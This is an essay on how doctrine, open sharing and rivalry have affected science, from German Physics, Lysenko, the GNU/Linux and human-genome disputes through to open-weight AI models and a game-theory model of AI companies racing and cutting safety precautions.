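The Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark led a movement called German Physics, which rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish and too abstract. The movement harmed some careers. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, as a "white Jew", and two years later the Munich chair he had expected went to Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern theory. But the movement never gained control of the discipline. At a debate in Munich in 1940 its representatives conceded that relativity and quantum mechanics had a place in physics, and the German uranium project relied on modern nuclear theory throughout.

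A German law of April 1933 dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university staff, largely regardless of their scientific views. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of dismissing scientists and of wartime bombing on German and Austrian science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the usual variation in output), while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades. Losing the most eminent scientists was particularly harmful because they would have attracted other good researchers. Waldinger's earlier *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found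 that the scientists who remained did not become less productive after losing good colleagues in their department. Most of the damage therefore came from the absence of the people dismissed and of those they would have attracted.

These estimates provide little evidence about the effect of German Physics. A national campaign against relativity would have affected departments with and without dismissals, so most of its effect would have cancelled out when Waldinger compared them. But the estimates do show that a government can do lasting damage to science by removing scientists, even if it doesn't interfere with their theories.

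In Soviet biology the two effects are harder to separate, because the state dismissed people in order to enforce the doctrine. Borinskaya and colleagues make a rough comparison with Nazi Germany, where by their count the government arrested and murdered two biologists and dismissed 39. At Vavilov's plant institute alone, the state executed at least ten leading researchers or let them die in custody. Another 12 served long terms of imprisonment or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Luk'ianenko's career suggests that the doctrine did less damage where a good scientist kept his post and paid it only lip service. Teaching suffered more, since a lecturer could not explain genetics while publicly denying that genes existed.

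### When results correct a doctrine

A bomb test shows within seconds whether the design works, but a new farming method takes at least a season to try, and the weather can hide its effect or be blamed for its failure. Lysenko exploited this delay by replacing each failed promise with a new one. When Stalin gave him seeds of a branching wheat in 1946, he promised to make it a success in two or three years, although breeders had already tried the wheat without success.

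Stalin needed grain at least as badly as he needed a bomb, but that need did not protect biology. It made him more receptive to Lysenko, because geneticists said new varieties would take four or five years. A ruler who needs a working result will protect competent people only if he can tell whether they or their rivals have produced one.

Even when failure became obvious, correcting it took a long time. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee during Stalin's last years. After Stalin died, Lysenko made new promises to Khrushchev and kept much of his power for another decade.

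By then the physicists could help, because they had kept their posts and gained prestige from the bomb. In 1955 several of them joined more than 300 scientists in signing a letter that demanded an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Biologists had organised the letter, but it carried more weight because the leaders of the nuclear and space programmes signed it. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and physics institutes opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957.

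### OpenAI's bet on scale

Lysenko was wrong, but a firm technical belief held ahead of the evidence can also be right, as OpenAI's early work on language models shows. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Some OpenAI researchers believed that these models would keep becoming more capable with scaling, which means using more computing power, more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the case for scaling in an unpublished document about a "big blob of compute", according to *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher.

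Senior researchers at DeepMind thought that language alone was too limited. Their best-known systems had learned by acting, in video games and the board game Go, and they expected general intelligence to need something similar. A model that has only read text might learn that "cup" often appears near "spill" without understanding what happens when a cup tips over. Researchers call the missing link between words and the world "grounding". In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, gave its safety team a talk that used arguments like Amodei's to predict that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) would arrive in about six years. *What just happened?* recalls that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was almost the only other person there who was sympathetic.

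OpenAI increased its bet in stages. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1, its first large language model, at a time when the company was also working on a video-game player and a robot hand. Amodei then pushed for the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which found that a model's prediction error, or loss L, fell steadily as its number of parameters N rose. With enough data and computing power,

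L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Researchers could train small, cheap models and use the curve to estimate how well a large, expensive one would do. They would also have found out early if the curve had flattened.

The results persuaded many sceptics. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. DeepMind also built large language models, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had been surprised that such systems acquired some grounding from language alone. He suggested that text might contain more information about the world than linguists had thought, and that human feedback during training might also supply some grounding.

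OpenAI got some things wrong. Its scaling paper advised spending most additional computing power on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat their own 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same computing power. For some purposes, how a model was trained also mattered more than its size. People who compared outputs preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained on human feedback to a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters. DeepMind's different priorities also produced AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures that could not have come from scaling up a chatbot.

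OpenAI's researchers also had beliefs that were much harder to test. Amodei argued that safety research needed more capable models, ones that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Others said that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and safer. *What just happened?* describes this second argument as practically unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always imagine a worse alternative, and argues that it helped people deceive themselves about their motives. Its author is a critic with strong views about former colleagues, but the contrast with scaling is fair. A training run could show within weeks that a prediction about loss was wrong, but no experiment could test a claim about how history would otherwise have gone.

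### Why conviction widens the range of results

OpenAI's success does not show that conviction improves results on average. Suppose that four approaches look equally promising, only one will work, and two laboratories each have 100 units of money. A committed laboratory spends everything on one approach, while a cautious one spends 25 on each. The value of each laboratory's result depends on how much it spends on the approach that works.

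| How value depends on spending | Committed laboratory | Cautious laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 100 or nothing, average 25 | Always 25 |
| Diminishing returns (10 × the square root of spending) | 100 or nothing, average 25 | Always 50 |
| No value below 50 units, then in proportion | 100 or nothing, average 25 | Always nothing |

The committed laboratory has a 25% chance of a great success in every row. Its average is equal to the cautious laboratory's in the first row, lower in the second and higher in the third. Scaling probably resembled the third row, because the early models had little practical use and the large ones were very expensive. If early experiments raised the committed laboratory's chance of choosing correctly from 25% to 50%, its average would double to 50. A laboratory that felt equally certain without the experiments would still average 25.

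Society can benefit from laboratories that are each committed to one approach, provided the approaches differ. If scaling had failed, OpenAI's investors would have borne most of the loss, and DeepMind would have continued with its own approach. The Soviet state made every biology department follow the same approach and dismissed the people who would have pursued another.

AI research has since become less varied without anyone banning the alternatives. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this to benchmarks, standard tests that score systems on the same task. Before the late 1980s, AI researchers had many competing theories and no agreed way to choose between them. The US government then steered the field towards measurable tasks, and progress became faster and easier to see. But benchmarks mostly rewarded accurate prediction, which favoured ever-larger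 models and the technology companies that could afford them. Other lines of research shrank, including some that might have produced systems that were easier to explain or used less energy. Benchmarks quickly identify weak models, but they cannot show what the approaches that lost funding would have achieved.

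## Open sharing against commercial control: Linux and the human genome

Outsiders can correct an organisation's mistakes, or build on its successes, only if they can see and reuse its work. In the 1990s, programmers and geneticists each fought among themselves over whether to allow this. Some believed that everyone should have the results, while others wanted to sell access to them.

### The GNU project and its licence

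Programmers write software as readable source code, then convert it into machine instructions that people mostly can't read. A company that sells only the machine instructions keeps control of the program, because customers cannot easily see how it works or change it.

Richard Stallman joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1971, when its programmers shared source code with anyone who asked. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman describes how this ended. A spin-off company hired away nearly all the laboratory's programmers in 1981, and new computers came with operating systems that required users to sign a nondisclosure agreement. He regarded signing one as a promise not to help his neighbours. In January 1984 he left his job so that MIT could not claim to own his work, and began writing GNU, a free replacement for the proprietary operating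 system Unix. By "free" he meant that users could run, study, change and share the software. He did not object to charging for it, and sold tapes of his text editor, Emacs, for $150.

MIT let people do almost anything with its X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, so computer makers put it into their proprietary systems and most users received it without the source code. Stallman wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to prevent the same thing happening to other programs. Anyone may use, copy and change a program under the GPL, but whoever distributes a changed version must supply its source code under the same licence. A bank that alters such a program for its own staff does not have to share its changes. If the bank sells the altered program, its customers are entitled to the source code and may pass it on. Stallman called this copyleft because it uses copyright to keep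 a program free.

Stallman was ideological about his purpose but often flexible about the means. He used Unix machines to write the replacement for Unix. He also let proprietary programs use GNU's C library, a collection of basic routines, because every rival system already had one and a ban would only have discouraged people from using GNU's. He kept the full GPL for Readline, a library for editing typed commands, and at least one developer made an application free software to use it.

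### Why the Hurd lost to Linux

By 1990 GNU had most of the parts of an operating system, including GCC, which compiles source code into machine instructions. It still lacked a kernel, the central program that shares out the processor, memory and devices. According to the GNU Project's own timeline, the developers considered an MIT kernel in 1986, then began negotiating with Carnegie Mellon University for its Mach kernel. In January 1990 they were doing no kernel work because they still hoped to use Mach, and a year later the university's lawyers were still deciding whether to release it on suitable terms.

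The GNU kernel, named the Hurd, had an ambitious design. A conventional kernel is one large program whose parts call each other directly. The Hurd was a set of separate programs that exchanged messages and ran on top of Mach, a microkernel that did only the most basic work. Stallman expected using Mach to save time, because other people had already debugged it. But faults in the Hurd could depend on the exact timing of messages between its programs, which made them very hard to find. The Hurd first started successfully in April 1994. Version 0.1 appeared in 1996 and version 0.9 in 2016.

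Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, announced his own kernel, Linux, on 25 August 1991. It had a conventional design and ran only on PCs with one family of Intel processors. Torvalds told Dr. Dobb's that he avoided long-range plans, let anybody contribute and filtered the changes people sent him. According to Sam Williams's *Free as in Freedom* (2002), Linux had between 20,000 and 100,000 users by late 1993. Volunteers could use and improve Linux while the Hurd's developers were still trying to get their kernel to start.

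Stallman had asked a friend to look at Linux, and the friend reported that it copied an inferior version of Unix and would not run on other kinds of computer. Stallman explains in *hurd and linux* that his team thought their own design was much more powerful and did not want to throw away years of work. The years already spent were a poor reason to continue, since they would not make the remaining work easier. The friend's criticism about other computers also went out of date, because volunteers adapted Linux to other processors. Eric Raymond, an early GNU contributor who became a critic of Stallman, told Sam Williams that the Free Software Foundation, the charity behind GNU, had drifted from building a usable system into research. Ian Murdock, who founded the Debian version of Linux, blamed excessive ambition and a fashion for microkernels.

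The belief that software should be free only partly caused the delay. It led the developers to wait for Mach's licence, but most of the later trouble came from a technical doctrine about how to build kernels. Someone with no interest in free software could have made the same mistake. Linux was also lucky. A lawsuit was holding up the free versions of Berkeley Unix, its most obvious rival, and Torvalds said at the time that he wouldn't have started if the GNU kernel had been ready.

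Linux also depended heavily on GNU. Torvalds used GCC to build the kernel, and people who ran Linux usually ran it with GNU's C library and command shell. His first licence required anyone who distributed Linux to include the source code, but forbade charging for it. Within about six months he found that the ban stopped useful services such as disk copying, and he switched to the GPL, partly because he appreciated GCC. He told Dr. Dobb's that the switch was "definitely the best thing I ever did".

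The GPL let companies such as Red Hat sell polished versions of Linux but required them to share any changes to the kernel that they distributed. Companies could therefore contribute without fearing that a competitor would turn their work into a closed product. The X Window System had become popular without this protection, so copyleft was not essential for wide use. But Torvalds, who called himself "a very pragmatic person", had this protection available because Stallman had cared enough about users' freedom to write the licence years earlier.

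### The split between free software and open source

In early 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, and some supporters of free software saw a chance to win over other companies. At a meeting on 3 February they adopted a new label, "open source", which Christine Peterson had suggested. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which grew out of the meeting, says the participants wanted to distinguish their business case from the philosophical and political associations of "free software". Peterson gives a different reason in *How I coined the term 'open source'*: newcomers thought "free" referred to the price. Raymond, who helped to found the Initiative, wrote in *The Origins of 'Open Source'* that the group needed "in effect a marketing campaign".

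"Free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, but their supporters disagree about why the source code should be available. Open-source advocates mostly argue that sharing produces better software. Stallman thinks users are entitled to control the software they run, even if a proprietary program works better. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, he accepts that the "open source" label persuaded many businesses to use and develop free software, but objects that people who choose it for practical advantages will switch when a proprietary program offers more. Linux's developers soon had to decide whether to use a proprietary program for its practical advantages.

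### BitKeeper and the creation of Git

Torvalds needed a better version control system, a program that records changes to source code and merges the work of many people. In February 2002 he chose BitKeeper, a proprietary product from Larry McVoy's company BitMover, as "the best tool for the job", according to Webster (2005) in *KernelTrap*. BitMover let free-software developers use BitKeeper at no charge but did not give them its source code, and the free licence barred people who worked on competing tools.

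Stallman protested on the kernel developers' mailing list in October 2002 that BitKeeper's licence gave users "only temporary privileges that we can revoke". McVoy (2002) replied that an open-source business could never pay to develop BitKeeper, and that his critics should have built a decent system of their own instead of complaining.

In February 2005 the free-software developer Andrew Tridgell wrote a program that could exchange data with BitKeeper. Barr collected accounts from both sides in *BitKeeper and Linux*. McVoy called Tridgell's work reverse engineering and feared that the program would corrupt the more than 10,000 copies of the Linux database in circulation. One user's tampering had already cost $35,000 to fix, and McVoy was spending about $500,000 a year on the free version. Tridgell replied that he had written the program without using BitKeeper and so had never been subject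 to its licence. BitMover withdrew the free version and gave the kernel developers three months to replace it.

Torvalds could have adopted an existing alternative but wrote his own, Git. GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025) dates Git's first recorded version to 7 April 2005 and reports that he wrote it in ten days. Git is free software under the GPL, and most of the world's programmers now use it.

Stallman had correctly identified the risk of relying on a tool that its owner could withdraw. In *Thank You, Larry McVoy*, he also argued that Linux had given BitKeeper publicity and taught people that proprietary software was acceptable if it was convenient. Torvalds thought the three years had been worthwhile. In *Linus on the BK withdrawal*, his message to the kernel developers, Torvalds (2005) said that BitKeeper had led them to track changes in finer detail and led him to trust his deputies with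 larger pieces of work. He wanted to keep both habits with whatever replaced BitKeeper.

The withdrawal did little lasting damage because BitMover had never controlled the kernel itself and Torvalds could write a replacement quickly. Most organisations that lose an essential supplier have neither advantage. The pragmatic choice to use BitKeeper also relied on developers who, on principle, had kept working on free alternatives while BitKeeper was better. Linux might have stayed with BitKeeper for longer if Tridgell had accepted the arrangement.

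### The race to sequence the human genome

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and genes are the stretches that carry instructions for making proteins. The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded by governments and charities, began in 1990 and planned to read the whole sequence by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new data on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. The laboratories wanted to encourage research and, according to one legal scholar, to discourage patents on genes. A laboratory that held back data could expect this to count against its next grant application.

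In May 1998 Craig Venter launched a company, soon named Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years. Its method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was to break many copies of the DNA into small random fragments, read them, and use computers to join them where they overlapped. The public project also used shotgun sequencing, but mostly on larger pieces that it had already mapped to places in the genome, which made reassembly easier but required more preparation. Celera could also use the public data, since the Bermuda rules made it available to everyone, including competitors.

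The public project then moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced the two drafts together at the White House, with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project. Both teams published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

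Celera protected its data with contracts. Anyone could view it on the company's website or order a free disc, provided they agreed not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academic researchers could publish results based on it. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a further licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said they paid because they "didn't want to wait for it."

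### How much Celera's restrictions cost

*Intellectual property rights and innovation*, by the economist Heidi Williams (2012), used this episode to measure how restrictions on existing data affect later research. When Celera published its draft in 2001, 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in her data, about 6%, had been sequenced only by Celera. The public project sequenced these genes in 2002 or 2003 and made the sequences free, so Celera's rights lasted two years at most. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers published up to 2009. She also recorded whether researchers had linked the gene to a disease or other trait, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

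Williams first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each by 2009, against 2.1 for the others, and laboratories used 3.0% of them in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. But part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the shortfall in papers fell from 40% of the average to about 15%, and the shortfall in diagnostic tests fell from 38% to about 23%.

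Her second comparison followed each gene over time, which removes any fixed difference between promising and unpromising genes. In simplified form, she estimated

research on gene g in year y = δ_g + γ_y + β × C_gy

where δ_g is the gene's usual level of research, γ_y covers anything that affected all genes that year, such as research funding, and C_gy is 1 while only Celera had the gene and 0 afterwards. The estimate of β was −0.11 papers a year, or about 45% of the average. Celera's control also reduced the chance of a known link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points, about 22% of the average. Research increased in the first year after a gene became free and stayed higher, so researchers had not simply saved up finished papers until the restrictions ended.

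The third comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers per year, but the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits. The results were consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

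From all three comparisons, Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. Based on the first, unadjusted comparison, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if Celera's genes had matched the others. The restrictions may have reduced research even by academics, whom Celera formally allowed to use the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the contract let her share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to reveal a product idea to Celera to negotiate a licence, and Celera could then develop the idea itself.

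Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. By contrast, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research or products. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications, and separately used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others. One possible explanation is that a patent publishes the gene's sequence, whereas researchers had to accept Celera's contract before they could see its data. If so, restricting access to information may do more harm than owning rights over its commercial use.

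The 20 to 30% figure compares Celera's genes with what would have happened if the same data had been free from 2001, so it also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Without Celera, researchers would have had to wait for the public project to reach those genes. Many observers thought the public project sped up because of competition from Celera, and Williams accepts that the benefit of an earlier genome could have outweighed the harm from the restrictions. Sequencing machines were also improving, so nobody can say how much of the two-year gain came from Celera.

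Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera to release its data, though the benefit would have been fairly small across the whole genome. If removing the restrictions had raised research on 6% of genes by a quarter, and those genes were otherwise typical, total research would have risen by about 1.5%. The loss was this small because the public project was committed to openness and kept going. If it had left the work to Celera in 1998, as a pragmatic government trying to save money might have done, the company could have controlled far more genes for far longer. Celera's ambition probably made the public project faster.

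### AI models with published weights

AI developers now face a similar choice about whether to release their models' weights (parameters). Anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt an open-weight model, and can keep using it even if the developer later objects. Users of a closed model depend on continued access to the developer's service, much as Linux's developers depended on BitKeeper.

Published weights give users less than source code does. Users can adjust the model's behaviour with further training, but they can't rebuild it or find out exactly what it learned from. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore also requires the code and either the training data or enough information about it. Most leading open-weight models do not meet this standard.

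Some groups publish models on principle. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) cites EleutherAI and BigScience, whose members wanted transparency, academic freedom and wider access to AI. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries contributed to BigScience's language model, BLOOM. But the project needed a supercomputer that the French government subsidised, and BLOOM never competed with the best commercial models. Volunteers cannot train a leading AI model on home PCs, the way Torvalds wrote his kernel. The most capable open models therefore come from companies that can afford the computing power, and those companies can decide to stop sharing their models.

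Meta, which owns Facebook, has been frank about its commercial reasons for sharing its Llama models. Linåker and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said wider use would help improve them. Meta sells advertising, so giving away a model cost it little direct revenue. Its licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept Llama from Meta's largest rivals. In July 2025, as Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading laboratories, Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited safety, but by then Meta also had more to lose by giving away its best work.

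The Chinese company DeepSeek has a stronger claim to be acting on principle. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model that competed with the best American ones, under a licence that let anyone sell services based on it or use its outputs to train other models. Large American cloud companies were soon offering R1 to their customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he saw open source as more cultural than commercial. But he also said that it helped to attract talented people, and DeepSeek did not badly need the possible revenue it gave up, because its parent, a hedge fund, could pay for research.

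Alibaba has been more selective. In January 2025 it withheld the weights of its flagship model, Qwen2.5-Max. It published many of its Qwen3 models under a permissive licence that April, but in September it offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so free models can attract customers who later pay for computing power or a better model. Withholding its flagships is hard to reconcile with a belief that everyone should have the most capable AI.

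Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, has published its best models, though with conditions. Its licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025 required very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently, which gave the little-known company free publicity. Moonshot could set stricter terms for later models, but like any developer it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Licences are another reason to doubt that openness will last. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's permissive terms are closer to the X Window System's than to the GPL, because they let another company improve the model and keep the result closed. Even a copyleft licence like the GPL would not bind the original developer, who owns the model and can release the next version on any terms. Linux is harder to close because thousands of contributors own parts of the code and would have to agree to new terms. Open-weight models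 rarely develop such a community. Studies reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main sharing site, accounted for 99% of downloads. They also found that developers gathered around each new model and soon moved on to the next.

Users can still benefit from a company that publishes model weights for purely commercial reasons, just as Linux benefited from Red Hat. The company's motive matters more for what it is likely to release later. OpenAI became less open as its models became more valuable, but it published the weights of two models in August 2025, when open rivals had become much stronger. Competition can therefore make a company more open or less open, and users who depend on open models are safer with several competing suppliers than with one company's promise.

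## Building a feared technology before a rival does: the atomic bomb and the AI companies

Celera's rivalry with the public project probably sped up the sequencing of the human genome, and few people regretted that. When a technology is dangerous, rivalry can lead the people who fear it most to build it before others do. Physicists who feared nuclear weapons urged the United States to develop them, and people who warned that AI could be catastrophic founded or joined the companies that now lead the field.

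### Szilard and the German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. If an atom released two neutrons when struck by one, and these struck other atoms, a small amount of material could release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Secrecy became much harder after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, asked other physicists not to publish results that would help someone build a bomb, but a group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939. He had more success in 1940, when his colleagues at Columbia University withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a worse result with their own graphite and came to rely on scarce heavy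 water from Norway.

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. In it Einstein warned that a uranium bomb might be possible, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and asked the government to speed up research. Szilard was now promoting the technology he had tried to keep secret, but he still aimed to prevent Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. The letter alone achieved little. The government's first grant was $6,000, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical.

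Germany decided against a similar programme in June 1942. Werner Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, probably too long to affect the war, and Speer needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German physicists continued with a small reactor project. The US Army took over the American programme that summer, so the Allies did most of the work on the bomb after Germany had decided not to build one.

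They did not know this. As Martin and Halina point out, the Allies assumed that Germany had a head start because it had been the centre of modern physics before the war. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Starting the project was a reasonable precaution given what Szilard could have known in 1939. It is harder to defend having no plan to reconsider it if the German threat disappeared.

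The United States later made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s its intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and American analysts pressed for a rapid build-up. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviets had four and the United States about 40. But governments also underestimate their rivals. Some American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

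### Why so few scientists left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

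Rotblat explained in a 1985 essay why others had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how their work was used. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that he had joined because of Germany, and that when Germany surrendered it never occurred to him to reconsider.

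Those who objected mostly tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, recommended demonstrating it in an uninhabited place instead of using it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that other countries would soon have their own bombs, and that a surprise attack would damage America's moral authority and make international control harder. A scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

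Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed in July. They said they had started the work to defend against a German bomb, and asked Truman not to use the weapon unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Army officers delayed the petition, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The signatories did not speak for all the scientists. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, only 19 opposed any military use.

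In 1939 the government needed the physicists because few other people understood what was possible. By July 1945 it had a working weapon and an army to deliver it. Scientists who wanted to set conditions on the bomb's use would have had the best chance of getting them accepted at the start, but that was when the fear of Germany made conditions seem least urgent.

### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to work out how careful competing teams would be. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's technology then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

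A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster likelier, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

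s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is greater than 1

If two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 took full precautions, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cut its safety level to 0.9, it would win 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

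The table shows variations on this example. Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams as alike, so the last two rows extend their model by adding a team that always takes full precautions and whose rivals know that it does.

| Situation | Safety of each racing team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing teams | 0.50 | 50% |
| Two racing teams, enmity reduced to 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Three racing teams | 0.33 | 67% |
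| One racing team and one fully careful team | 0.82 | 12% |
| Two racing teams and one fully careful team | 0.48 | 50% |

A careful team greatly reduces the danger if it replaces a reckless one. If it instead joins two teams that are already racing, it makes almost no difference, because it wins only about 4% of the time. If it starts cutting corners to keep up, it makes the danger greater than if it had stayed out.

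These results depend heavily on the assumption that cutting precautions makes a team much faster. If μ were 2, so that capability mattered twice as much, two teams would take full precautions even at maximum enmity. The model also assumes that the first team to finish gets everything, that nobody can punish a careless team, and that the number of teams is fixed.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if both know each other's. A weak team that knows it is weak cuts more corners, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. The Allies, however, did not know whether they had a rival at all. Discovering that there is no rival removes the reason to race, and with only one team the model predicts full precautions.

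### The argument that careful people should lead

The founders of the leading AI companies have all argued in some form that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to develop it. Shane Legg gave talks on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before he co-founded DeepMind, according to *What just happened?*, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis has called for an international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to manage the final stages of AGI development. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that year. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, calls its strategy a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

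Each company's founders could therefore point to an existing laboratory as the less trustworthy rival. In the model, this distrust counts as enmity, which makes a team more willing to take risks to beat its rivals. Each new company also increased the number of teams. *What just happened?* objects that Dario Amodei's work on scaling at OpenAI did much to create the race that Anthropic, under his leadership, now says it must win.

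The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind shows how information can spread a race from one company to another. Irving knew that OpenAI had built unreleased language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he could not say so. According to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *What just happened?*, he told his new colleagues they had to improve and argued that language was a more promising route to AGI than Hassabis believed. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher.

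The model leaves out some benefits of having careful people among the leading developers. They can develop safety methods that rivals copy, and governments may listen to their warnings. One commenter on *What just happened?* argues that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have built AI even if everyone worried about it had stayed away from the companies. Politicians would then have heard warnings only from outsiders, while the companies campaigned against them. Another commenter notes that people paid attention to Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings about OpenAI partly because he had worked there.

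The comparison with the bomb may also exaggerate the importance of coming first. Martin and Halina, writing around 2019, thought that AI had more in common with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments had to regulate before it could work on a large scale. If AI spreads like electricity, coming second is not a disaster and there is time to correct mistakes. They also observed that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's. That is now out of date, since five technology companies invest more each year than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, but the higher spending does not make it any clearer what a company would have to achieve to win.

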